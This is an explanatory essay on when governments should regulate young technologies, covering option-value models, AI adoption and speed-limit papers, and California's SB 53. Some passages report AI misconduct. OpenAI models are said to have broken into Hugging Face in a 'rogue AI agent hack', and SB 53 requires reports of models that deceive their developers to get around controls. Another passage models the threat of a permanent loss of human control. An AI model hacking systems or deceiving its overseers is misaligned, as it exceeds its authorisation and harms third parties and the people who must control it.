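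Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He therefore disagrees with supporters of early action mainly over whether the harm must be immediate. By that standard, the American ban on CFC spray cans came too soon. The damage from CFCs was serious and slow to reverse, but in 1974 nobody had measured any, and most of it was decades away.

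### What a mistaken rule costs

How early a rule comes is a poor guide to whether it will do harm. The recording law came five years after digital tape, and the most expensive reactor rules came after utilities had placed their orders. The restrictions on mirror life have come before the organism exists and so far have done almost no harm. It is more useful to estimate the harm a rule would do if it turned out to be a mistake, which is roughly the benefit it blocks each year multiplied by the number of years before someone removes it. A ban on blinding lasers blocks so little benefit that it could be permanent. Rules that keep a country burning coal do substantial harm every year, so it is important that officials can change them quickly.

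The result also depends on what people use instead. When governments banned CFCs in spray cans, manufacturers switched to safer substitutes. When Congress put a levy on music recorders, people switched to computers, which the levy didn't cover. When reactors became too expensive, utilities often built coal plants, which were more dangerous. Before restricting a technology, a government can usually find out what its users would turn to, which takes much less foresight than predicting the technology's future.

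While a technology is young, the hardest thing to estimate is the benefit that early action would block. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 could not have estimated the value of the insulin that bacteria would later make. Their pause was short, so being wrong about the danger did them little harm.

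## How can a government weigh acting now against waiting to learn more?

A government can usually put off a decision about a young technology. Waiting lets it learn more, but the harm continues in the meantime and correction may become more expensive. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when the information is worth the delay. The answer depends mostly on which mistakes the government could undo later.

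### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth $100 million. The wild valley is worth either nothing or $160 million, with equal chances, and a one-year survey will show which. Its average value is $80 million, so building today gains $20 million on average. If the government waits for the survey, it builds only if the valley turns out to be worthless. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $100 million, or $50 million on average.

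Waiting is therefore worth $30 million more than building now, minus the value of a year's lost electricity. The $30 million is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists only because nobody can restore a flooded valley. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, it would have no reason to wait.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a version the same year. It favours early action on pollution. If a pollutant never goes away, uncertainty about its harm is a reason to emit less of it now.

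The American economist Robert Pindyck added that policies can be irreversible too. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), he explains that these sunk costs favour waiting, while irreversible harm favours acting now, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects. He cites a 1992 model by Charles Kolstad in which the prospect of learning quickly is a reason to pollute less at first, as long as the policy has no sunk costs. If some of the cost is sunk, that prospect can be a reason to pollute either more or less at first.

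According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, economic irreversibility is often the stronger of the two opposing kinds. Sims counts political inflexibility as part of it, so the case for waiting is stronger when nobody will be able to repeal a law once it passes.

### A policy that costs $2 billion

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example with invented numbers. A government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant either today or in ten years.

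| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Emissions per year without the policy | 300,000 tons |
| θ | Yearly harm from each ton in the environment | $20 today, then $10 or $30 with equal chances |
| δ | Share of the pollutant that disappears each year | 2% |
| r | Yearly discount rate | 4% |
| K | Cost of the policy, all of it sunk | $2 billion |
| T | Length of the wait | 10 years |

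Each ton does less harm every year as it decays, and the discount rate shrinks later harm further, so a ton emitted today does θ/(r + δ), or $333, of harm in total. Ending all emissions is worth:

B = E × θ / (r × (r + δ)) = $2.5 billion

Subtracting the $2 billion cost leaves a gain of $0.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy today.

If the government waits, it will know after ten years whether θ is $30 or $10. At $30 the policy is worth $3.75 billion and the government adopts it. At $10 the policy is worth only $1.25 billion, less than it costs, and the government drops it. Pindyck compares what acting now costs and gains relative to this plan:

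extra cost of acting now = K × (1 − ½ × e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

extra benefit of acting now = B × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × B(low) × e^(−rT) = $1.243 billion

The term e^(−rT) is today's value of a dollar ten years away, about 67 cents, and B(low) is the $1.25 billion. The extra cost of acting now comes from paying $2 billion for certain today instead of having a half chance of paying it later. The extra benefit comes from avoiding ten years of emissions, plus the later emissions that a government that waited would allow in the mild case. Waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

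Waiting ten years to adopt a policy worth $0.5 billion costs $0.165 billion. But waiting also gives the government a half chance of avoiding a $0.75 billion mistake, and that chance is worth $0.251 billion today. This option value exceeds the cost of the delay by $0.087 billion.

That margin is small, and modest changes to the example reverse it. The table shows each plan's gain over never acting, in billions of dollars. The last two rows are an extension that is not in Pindyck's paper.

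| Case | Act now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pindyck's starting numbers | 0.500 | 0.587 | Waiting, by 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays half as fast | 1.000 | 0.838 | Acting now, by 0.162 |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | 0.500 | 1.005 | Waiting, by 0.505 |
| Slower decay and wider uncertainty | 1.000 | 1.341 | Waiting, by 0.341 |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.684 | 0.587 | Acting now, by 0.098 |
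| Policy costs 12.9% more after ten years | 0.500 | 0.500 | Neither |
| Policy costs 40% more after ten years | 0.500 | 0.318 | Acting now, by 0.182 |

If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, each ton does harm for longer and the policy is worth $3 billion. Delay then costs twice as much, and the option value of waiting falls because adopting the policy in the mild case is a smaller mistake. Acting now is therefore worth $0.162 billion more than waiting.

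### Why more uncertainty can favour waiting

Suppose the future harm will be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30. The average is still $20, but waiting becomes much more attractive, even though the worst case is worse. Waiting is then worth about half a billion dollars more than acting now.

Acting now and waiting lead to different final decisions only if the news is good. If the harm turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy either way, and waiting only delays it. If the harm turns out to be low, a government that acted early is stuck with a policy it regrets. It loses $0.75 billion if the harm is $10 a ton, and the whole $2 billion if the harm is zero. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle", adapting a "bad news principle" that Ben Bernanke stated for business investment in 1983.

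The principle holds only if the average stays the same. People who worry about a dangerous technology usually think the worst case is worse than others believe, but not that the best case is correspondingly better. If the high figure rises from $30 to $50 while the low one stays at $10, and today's harm rises with the average to $30, acting now is better by $0.33 billion. Great uncertainty can therefore favor either waiting or acting, depending on whether it also raises the expected harm.

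The case for waiting is stronger still when information never stops arriving. In Pindyck's 1998 model, the harm per ton drifts up and down at random and the government can adopt the policy at any time. It should hold off until the expected benefit reaches a certain multiple of the cost:

multiple = γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

σ measures how much the harm per ton typically changes in a year, and the formula assumes this harm has no upward trend. At a discount rate of 4%, the benefit must be 1.4 times the cost if the harm changes by 10% a year, twice the cost at 20%, and 3.7 times at 40%. A government that followed this rule would reject many policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the rule assumes the policy will still be available later at the same price.

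### Getting some of the money back

Acting early is less risky if a government can recover part of a policy's cost by cancelling it. Pindyck assumes the government can recover a fraction φ of the $2 billion after ten years, perhaps because much of the cost was yearly payments that could stop.

If φ is below 0.625, the option to cancel is worthless because, even in the mild case, letting emissions resume does $1.25 billion of harm, more than the refund. At φ = 0.9, the government gets back $1.8 billion, so cancelling is worthwhile in the mild case, and acting now beats waiting by $0.098 billion. The two choices break even at φ = 0.754, whether the possible future harms are $10 and $30 or $0 and $40, because a government that can cancel also benefits from good news. In this example, making a policy about three-quarters recoverable is enough to remove the advantage that wider uncertainty gives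 to waiting.

A smaller policy can help in a similar way. In another version of his model, Pindyck lets the government choose how much to cut, with each further ton costing more than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million when the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently, but acting now is better by $76 million when it costs $1,000. At $1,000, even the mild outcome would justify cutting 79,167 tons a year, so a government could make that cut today without any risk of finding later that it had cut too much. Real governments can often make a small cut now and a larger one later, although Pindyck's model does not allow this.

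### If the policy gets more expensive every year

Pindyck's policy costs $2 billion whenever the government adopts it. This leaves out the main argument for acting early on a technology that is spreading, which is that the policy will cost more later. To include it, we can set the cost after ten years to K × (1 + g), where K is the cost now and g is the inflation-adjusted increase over the decade, and keep everything else the same.

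Waiting then gives a 50% chance of gaining $3.75 billion minus the higher cost, discounted over ten years. This is worth the same as acting now, $0.5 billion, when g is about 12.9%, or 1.2% a year. At g = 40%, roughly the Council of Economic Advisers' average for a decade of delay in climate policy, acting now is worth $0.18 billion more than waiting. If the harm turned out to be high, the government would still be right to adopt the policy later, but it would gain much less from it.

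If waiting raises the cost by more than 87.5%, the policy will no longer be worth adopting, even after the worst news. A government that waits will then never act, so waiting has no option value. The correction window has closed, in the sense that no possible discovery would justify paying for the correction. Some cost increases may be far larger than 87.5%, as with California's weeds.

The more uncertain the future harm is, the more the cost has to rise over the decade for acting now to be better than waiting. If the harm could be either $0 or $40 a ton, the cost has to rise by about 75%.

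Assuming that the truth is certain to emerge within ten years also favours waiting. Suppose instead that nothing new may come to light, in which case the government adopts the policy anyway on the original odds. If the policy's cost is constant, waiting is better only if the chance of learning the answer is above about 66%. The government learned almost nothing about leaded petrol in the ten years after 1926, because it had stopped looking. A government that wants to justify a delay should therefore be able to name the study it is waiting for.

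### Adopting a technology while learning about it

The government in Pindyck's model chooses when to adopt a single policy, but with a new technology it may have to choose how fast millions of people start using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

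Society learns simply by watching. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. An industry should switch when:

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of everything that would be lost

In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind starts at 20%. If it is, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology would then be stuck with damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The industries with the least to lose adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows.

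In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. When the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement makes the eventual disaster bigger, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay hardly matter. Adoption can still start sooner with the faster technology. Under the model's equations, the first industries switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one, because the gains from switching grow sooner.

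The result also reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is still best then, but faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster. To use this model, a government therefore needs to know whether the worst plausible damage exceeds the benefits, which is often what people are arguing about.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each industry would correct this, but the government would need to know in detail how much harm the technology could do in each one. A simpler rule, which bars the industries with the greatest potential for harm from using the technology until a set date, is also better than no rule. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and add that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

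### Harm that shows up only in use

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. This is plausible for a drug in clinical trials, but much less so for a social network. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes only this assumption. The result is nearly the opposite advice, because if only real use reveals the harm, delaying adoption also delays discovering it.

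As a simple example of the model, suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage in each. If the government can't learn whether the technology is harmful, it should allow its use only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But suppose full use in the first period reveals the answer, and the government can then withdraw the technology. At a 30% chance of harm, allowing it loses an average of 0.2 units in the first period but gains an average of 0.7 in the second, because the government continues only if the technology is safe. With this option to withdraw, trying the technology is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 40%.

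If the government can't withdraw the technology, it faces a tradeoff, because wider use is more likely to reveal the harm but leaves more people stuck with it. The prospect of learning should lead an optimistic government to allow less use at first and a mildly pessimistic one to allow more. At a 20% chance of harm, a government that could not learn would allow full use, while one that can learn should start with about two thirds of full use. At 26%, a government that could not learn would allow no use, while one that can learn should start with just under half.

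Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for medicines, building materials and other physical products, but doubts that it works where the harm depends on how people react. A social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. He also wants governments to invest in limiting the damage, and to fund alternative designs so that they have something to switch to if the dominant one turns out badly.

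His model correctly implies that banning a technology can hide its effects, but it assumes that widespread use reveals harm within one period. Leaded petrol was widely used for decades before anyone proved that it harmed the public. People learn from use only if somebody measures the results and compares them with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison gets harder as adoption spreads, because fewer people remain unexposed. A government would probably learn more from a staggered release, with some places starting later, than from immediate release everywhere.

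Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose deciding case by case. The regulator first decides whether to release a system immediately or put it through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either releases or withdraws the system. They favour this over a tax on expected harm because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

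### Speed limits

A government often doesn't know whether it will learn more from a technology's use or from the passage of time, and it usually knows less than the company developing the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for both ways of learning and look for a rule that works even when the government lacks this knowledge. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap only as reassuring evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap pays no tax or penalty.

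Their main theorem compares rules by their worst case, which is the combination of private information and company motives that would turn out worst for society under each rule. Among all the rules they consider, the speed limit does best in its worst case. The basic idea of the proof is that if the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen with its own information. If the company stops short, it must have seen something worrying. Because the company cares less about harm than society does, anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society too.

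According to a second theorem, the speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would also have good reason to keep later. This matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect the regulator to abandon.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and more of it is better in the first case and worse in the second.
- Nobody can scale the technology back once it has grown.
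- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company is more willing to take risks than society is.
- The regulator can enforce the cap perfectly.

The assumption that nothing can be scaled back makes caution more valuable than it would be if a government could partly withdraw the technology. The assumption about risk may also be wrong. A company that fears lawsuits might stop a product that society would want, and the cap would not help.

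*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a hard cap can be safer than a tax. Under a simple tax on risky research, a company can become slightly more optimistic with every month in which nothing goes wrong, always just enough for it to continue but never enough for society to agree that it should. This is most likely when the possible harm is rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash, because there is no sign of harm until the disaster happens. A cap stops the company regardless of how optimistic it has become.

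The 2026 paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. It also argues that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a lot. That version is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Promising low risk and a short delay

Governments that want to slow a technology often promise not to slow it too much, for example because a rival country might catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can meet both aims for frontier AI. In the paper's model, the danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides.

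The example takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The regulator promises that the risk will stay below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and that no milestone will come more than 12 months late.

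Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes just under three months, and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the example assumes, no rule the regulator chooses can keep both promises.

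Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the developer can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. At the 69% level, this cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any plan can keep both promises.

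Pausing later is sometimes better than pausing at the start. If safety research becomes three times as productive on stronger models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a one-year pause is month 9. This lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%, and a pause that late can come after the risk has passed a strict limit. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by restricting research computing raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models are around for longer before the period ends.

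The paper states that these magnitudes are judgments, not estimates, and that it assumes enforcement and the measurement of risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The useful result is the order of the steps. A regulator should first find out whether its promises are compatible, which would require evidence about how productive safety research is.

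### The numbers a government has to bring itself

A government can't learn from any of these models how likely the harm is. Pindyck's even odds are invented. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, and doubled that figure to cover lesser harms. In a forecasting study that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite, the 75th-percentile estimate of extreme risks from AI was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

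A government that can't settle on the probability of serious harm can instead calculate how high it would have to be to justify acting now. In Pindyck's example, with today's harm set at the average of the two future values, acting now beats waiting if the chance of the high-harm outcome is above 57%. That threshold falls to 40% if the policy will cost 40% more in ten years, and to 30% if correction will no longer be possible by then. Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above the threshold. If their estimates differ a hundredfold, they often won't agree on that either, and their effort is better spent making the policy cheaper or easier to cancel.

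The models also assume a regulator that wants what is best for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for one that knows less than the company, but not for one that serves the company's interests. In practice, a rule may suit the manufacturer, as the American lead ceiling of 1926 did. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry they regulate. They may also fear being blamed for an accident more than for preventing a benefit that nobody sees.

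Weak enforcement can eliminate the expected gain from acting now. If there is a one-in-five chance that Pindyck's policy will cost $2 billion and achieve nothing, the expected gain from adopting it today falls from $0.5 billion to zero. Waiting ten years is still worth about $0.34 billion, even if enforcement doesn't improve, because the government would pay for the policy only if the harm turned out to be high.

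## Which early measures leave room to correct mistakes?

Officials who can't predict what a technology will do can still choose measures that are easy to undo. This was Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma. He expected predictions about young technologies to fail, so he wanted governments and companies to plan for being wrong. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his test, under which a decision is easy to correct when a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does little damage before somebody fixes it.

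According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge looked at how long it takes to find and repair a mistake, what the repair costs, and how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. When the cost of repair was unknown, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because a mistake would then waste the least money. He saw long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

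Nuclear power has all four. In a 1983 book, Collingridge studied its history in Britain, France and the United States and concluded that mistakes in nuclear policy were very expensive and slow to correct. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, the plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, and the growth then seems to confirm the forecast.

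Flexibility can cost money. Suppose a utility may need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can order one large station for $3 billion, which takes ten years to build, or add ten small ones at $360 million each, which take two years each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost $0.6 billion more. If the utility needs only 400 megawatts, it can stop after four small stations and spend $1.56 billion less than it would have on the large one. Ignoring interest, the small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of low demand is above about 28%.

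Croy objects that this kind of calculation needs the forecast that Collingridge thought impossible. Early on, nobody knows how often mistakes will happen or how serious they will be, so it's unclear how much flexibility is needed. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible route may be better. Croy would settle for having some easily corrected options among those that developers pursue. The objection is fair, but the utility only has to judge whether the chance of low demand is above or below 28%, which doesn't take a precise forecast.

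### Preparing to regulate

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a similar strategy for AI policy, which they call *radical optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well. The strategy rests on four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI may bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
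- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
- A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The third assumption is their main argument against leaving AI to the market. They suspect that people who favour this quietly doubt that AI will become that powerful. If AI does, the government will step in anyway, and it may regulate harshly or incompetently if it is unprepared. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies might themselves prefer a capable regulator if the public suddenly demanded rules.

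Winter and Bullock also reject the strict form of the *precautionary principle*, which bars people from doing anything that might be dangerous until they have shown it to be safe. They argue that every revolutionary technology would fail that test, and that a ban can do more harm than the risk it prevents. They object less to the EU's version, in which officials compare the cost of a rule with the cost of going without it. Detailed early rules also require foresight that governments seldom have, as the 1992 levy on music recorders showed. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discuss the risk that precautionary rules will arrive before regulators have the expertise to enforce them.

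The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, as long as the burden on companies stays small. They would put information first, with companies publishing what they safely can and sending sensitive details to a government office. A Biden administration proposal, for example, would have required about five companies to email the US Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

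They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves and pay enough to hire people who understand them. Britain's AI Security Institute already has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. A reserve of private-sector experts could help in an emergency.

Regulators should be able to update the definitions that decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, set a training-cost threshold of $100 million that would soon have been out of date. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have taken a new law, whereas a regulator with the authority to change it could have acted much faster.

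### What happens if nobody does anything

Legislators can build the chance of correction into a law in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens by default. The default matters because new laws are hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

| Instrument | How it works | What happens if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless legislators renew it | The rule disappears |
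| Scheduled review | Officials must reassess the rule by a set date | The rule stays as it is |
| Trigger | The rule starts when a measurement passes a set level | The rule starts |
| Standby power | Legislators grant a power now for officials to use later | The power stays unused |
| Disclosure law | Companies publish or report facts about their technology | The information piles up |

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless its supporters win the argument for it again. This removes bad rules that nobody would bother to repeal, but it can remove good ones too. American security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time. Renewal can also become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an end date on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause is most useful for a rule that would block large benefits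 if it were a mistake, and least useful for a rule against a danger that will remain after the rule expires.

Officials can ignore a scheduled review. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in the air in 1978 but did not change it until 2008, after an environmental group won a court order. The new limit was a tenth of the old one. Review clauses work better if outsiders can go to court when officials miss the deadline.

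With a trigger, legislators agree in advance on what to measure, what level requires action and what that action will be. People who disagree about whether a danger exists may still agree on what to do if a test reveals it. Adaptive speed limits are similar, since reassuring evidence raises the cap. The weak point of a trigger is its measurement, which can become outdated. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with an eighth of that amount will be as capable as the weakest models the law originally covered, but the law won't apply to it.

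A standby power saves the time it would take to pass a new law, but officials may be reluctant to give it up. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end an emergency a president has declared, but it ignored this duty for decades. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

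Eguiluz and colleagues favour another tool, the regulatory sandbox. They present the EU's AI Act as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma partly because it includes one. Companies test a system under official supervision before they sell it, and officials can suspend the test if something goes wrong. Mistakes in a sandbox are small and quick to find, as Collingridge wanted, but only if the harm can appear in a small trial.

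### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, combines disclosure with a scheduled review. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must:

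- publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

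A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The companies write their own plans, and the state sets no safety standard. But a company that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company of this size.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. The law is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

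California's AI safety law produced little information when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned about the incident anyway because OpenAI gave its own account, which the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported.

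The definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap for theft. A company has to report the theft of a model's trained parameters only once it has led to injury, death or a catastrophe. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so by then the best chance to limit the damage will have passed. The law does cover one kind of warning sign before anyone is hurt. A company must report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

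The scheduled review may not fix these gaps. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update three definitions, all concerning which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of an incident, and the legislature can ignore its advice. The first official summary of incident reports is also due in 2027, but it will not name companies.

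SB 53 has been more useful for holding companies to their own promises. A complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI could face a penalty under SB 53. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

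The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. So an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal acts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

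OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists their proposals, which would move SB 53 from a disclosure law toward ordinary safety regulation.

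| Subject | SB 53 today | Proposal of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standard | Each company writes its own | The state sets a minimum for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | Companies describe how they use it | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Mostly after serious harm | Required for more kinds of incident |
| Dangerous models | No power to stop them | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
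| AI that designs its own successor | Companies report risks from internal use | The state can cap its development and use |

None of these proposals is law yet. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators agree that they are urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A separate law already provides for state-approved auditors, but companies don't have to use them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's laws on safety plans and incident reporting with those passed by New York and Illinois.

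### When preparation isn't enough

Preparing to act can end up replacing action. The 1926 inquiry into leaded petrol recommended more research but did not require anyone to do it. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but it arranged further talks. Helped by the discovery of the ozone hole, those talks produced binding limits 30 months after the convention.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, but they give no precise test for when, such as a deadline or a trigger. Preparation is still valuable because it shortens the policy lag, and a shorter lag matters most when a harm grows fast.

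Another objection is that information is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and pass it on, but SB 53 does not let it order a company to stop using a model. Winter and Bullock reply that better-informed legislators will write better rules later. This is reasonable if the harm grows slowly enough for the legislature to respond. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has moved from supporting disclosure to calling for binding rules.

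Officials who are given the power to act may misuse it. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They believe the US government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute with the Pentagon. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found that one of the government's measures was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another.

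For the powers they do recommend, Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians, including the White House. That is little protection if the White House supports the abuse of those powers. A shutdown power like the one California is considering would be safer if it applied only to defined emergencies, expired after a few weeks and allowed a quick appeal to a court.

### Harms that leave no second chance

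Supporters of precaution reply that being able to correct mistakes doesn't help if the first one is fatal. Collingridge's own test supports them for some technologies. A ban on mirror life is the more flexible choice because a government can lift it at any time, whereas nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil. Keeping options open can therefore require a strict rule. Winter and Bullock partly recognise this when they urge AI companies to guard their models against theft, because a government can't restrict a model that a foreign rival has already copied.

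Some scholars argue that if a catastrophe would be infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles AI policy, because advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian countries would probably continue their research if democracies stopped.

Comparing probabilities is more useful than comparing infinities. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, so it makes survival more likely only if it lowers the risk from AI itself by more than that. Someone who thinks ten more years of safety research would cut that risk from 5% to 3% should favour the delay, while someone who puts the whole risk below 1% should oppose it. A delay in one country lowers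 the risk by less if other countries carry on, which weakens the case for it.

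## How fast can governments act once they decide to?

Even a well-designed measure does no good until somebody enforces it. The policy lag, which determines how early work on a fast-growing problem must begin, has four stages. Somebody in government notices the problem, people with enough power decide to act, officials write a rule and get it passed, and somebody enforces it. The slowest stage differs from case to case. In the table, "deciding" ends with the first formal proposal or negotiation.

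| Measure | Warning | Deciding | Writing and passing | Enforcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American limits on lead in petrol | Patterson's paper, 1965 | 7 years | 21 months | Over 2 years of lawsuits |
| Montreal Protocol | Measured ozone loss, May 1985 | 19 months | 9 months | 15 months until it took effect |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Advocates' warning, August 2021 | 3 months | 33 months | 24 months until fines were possible |

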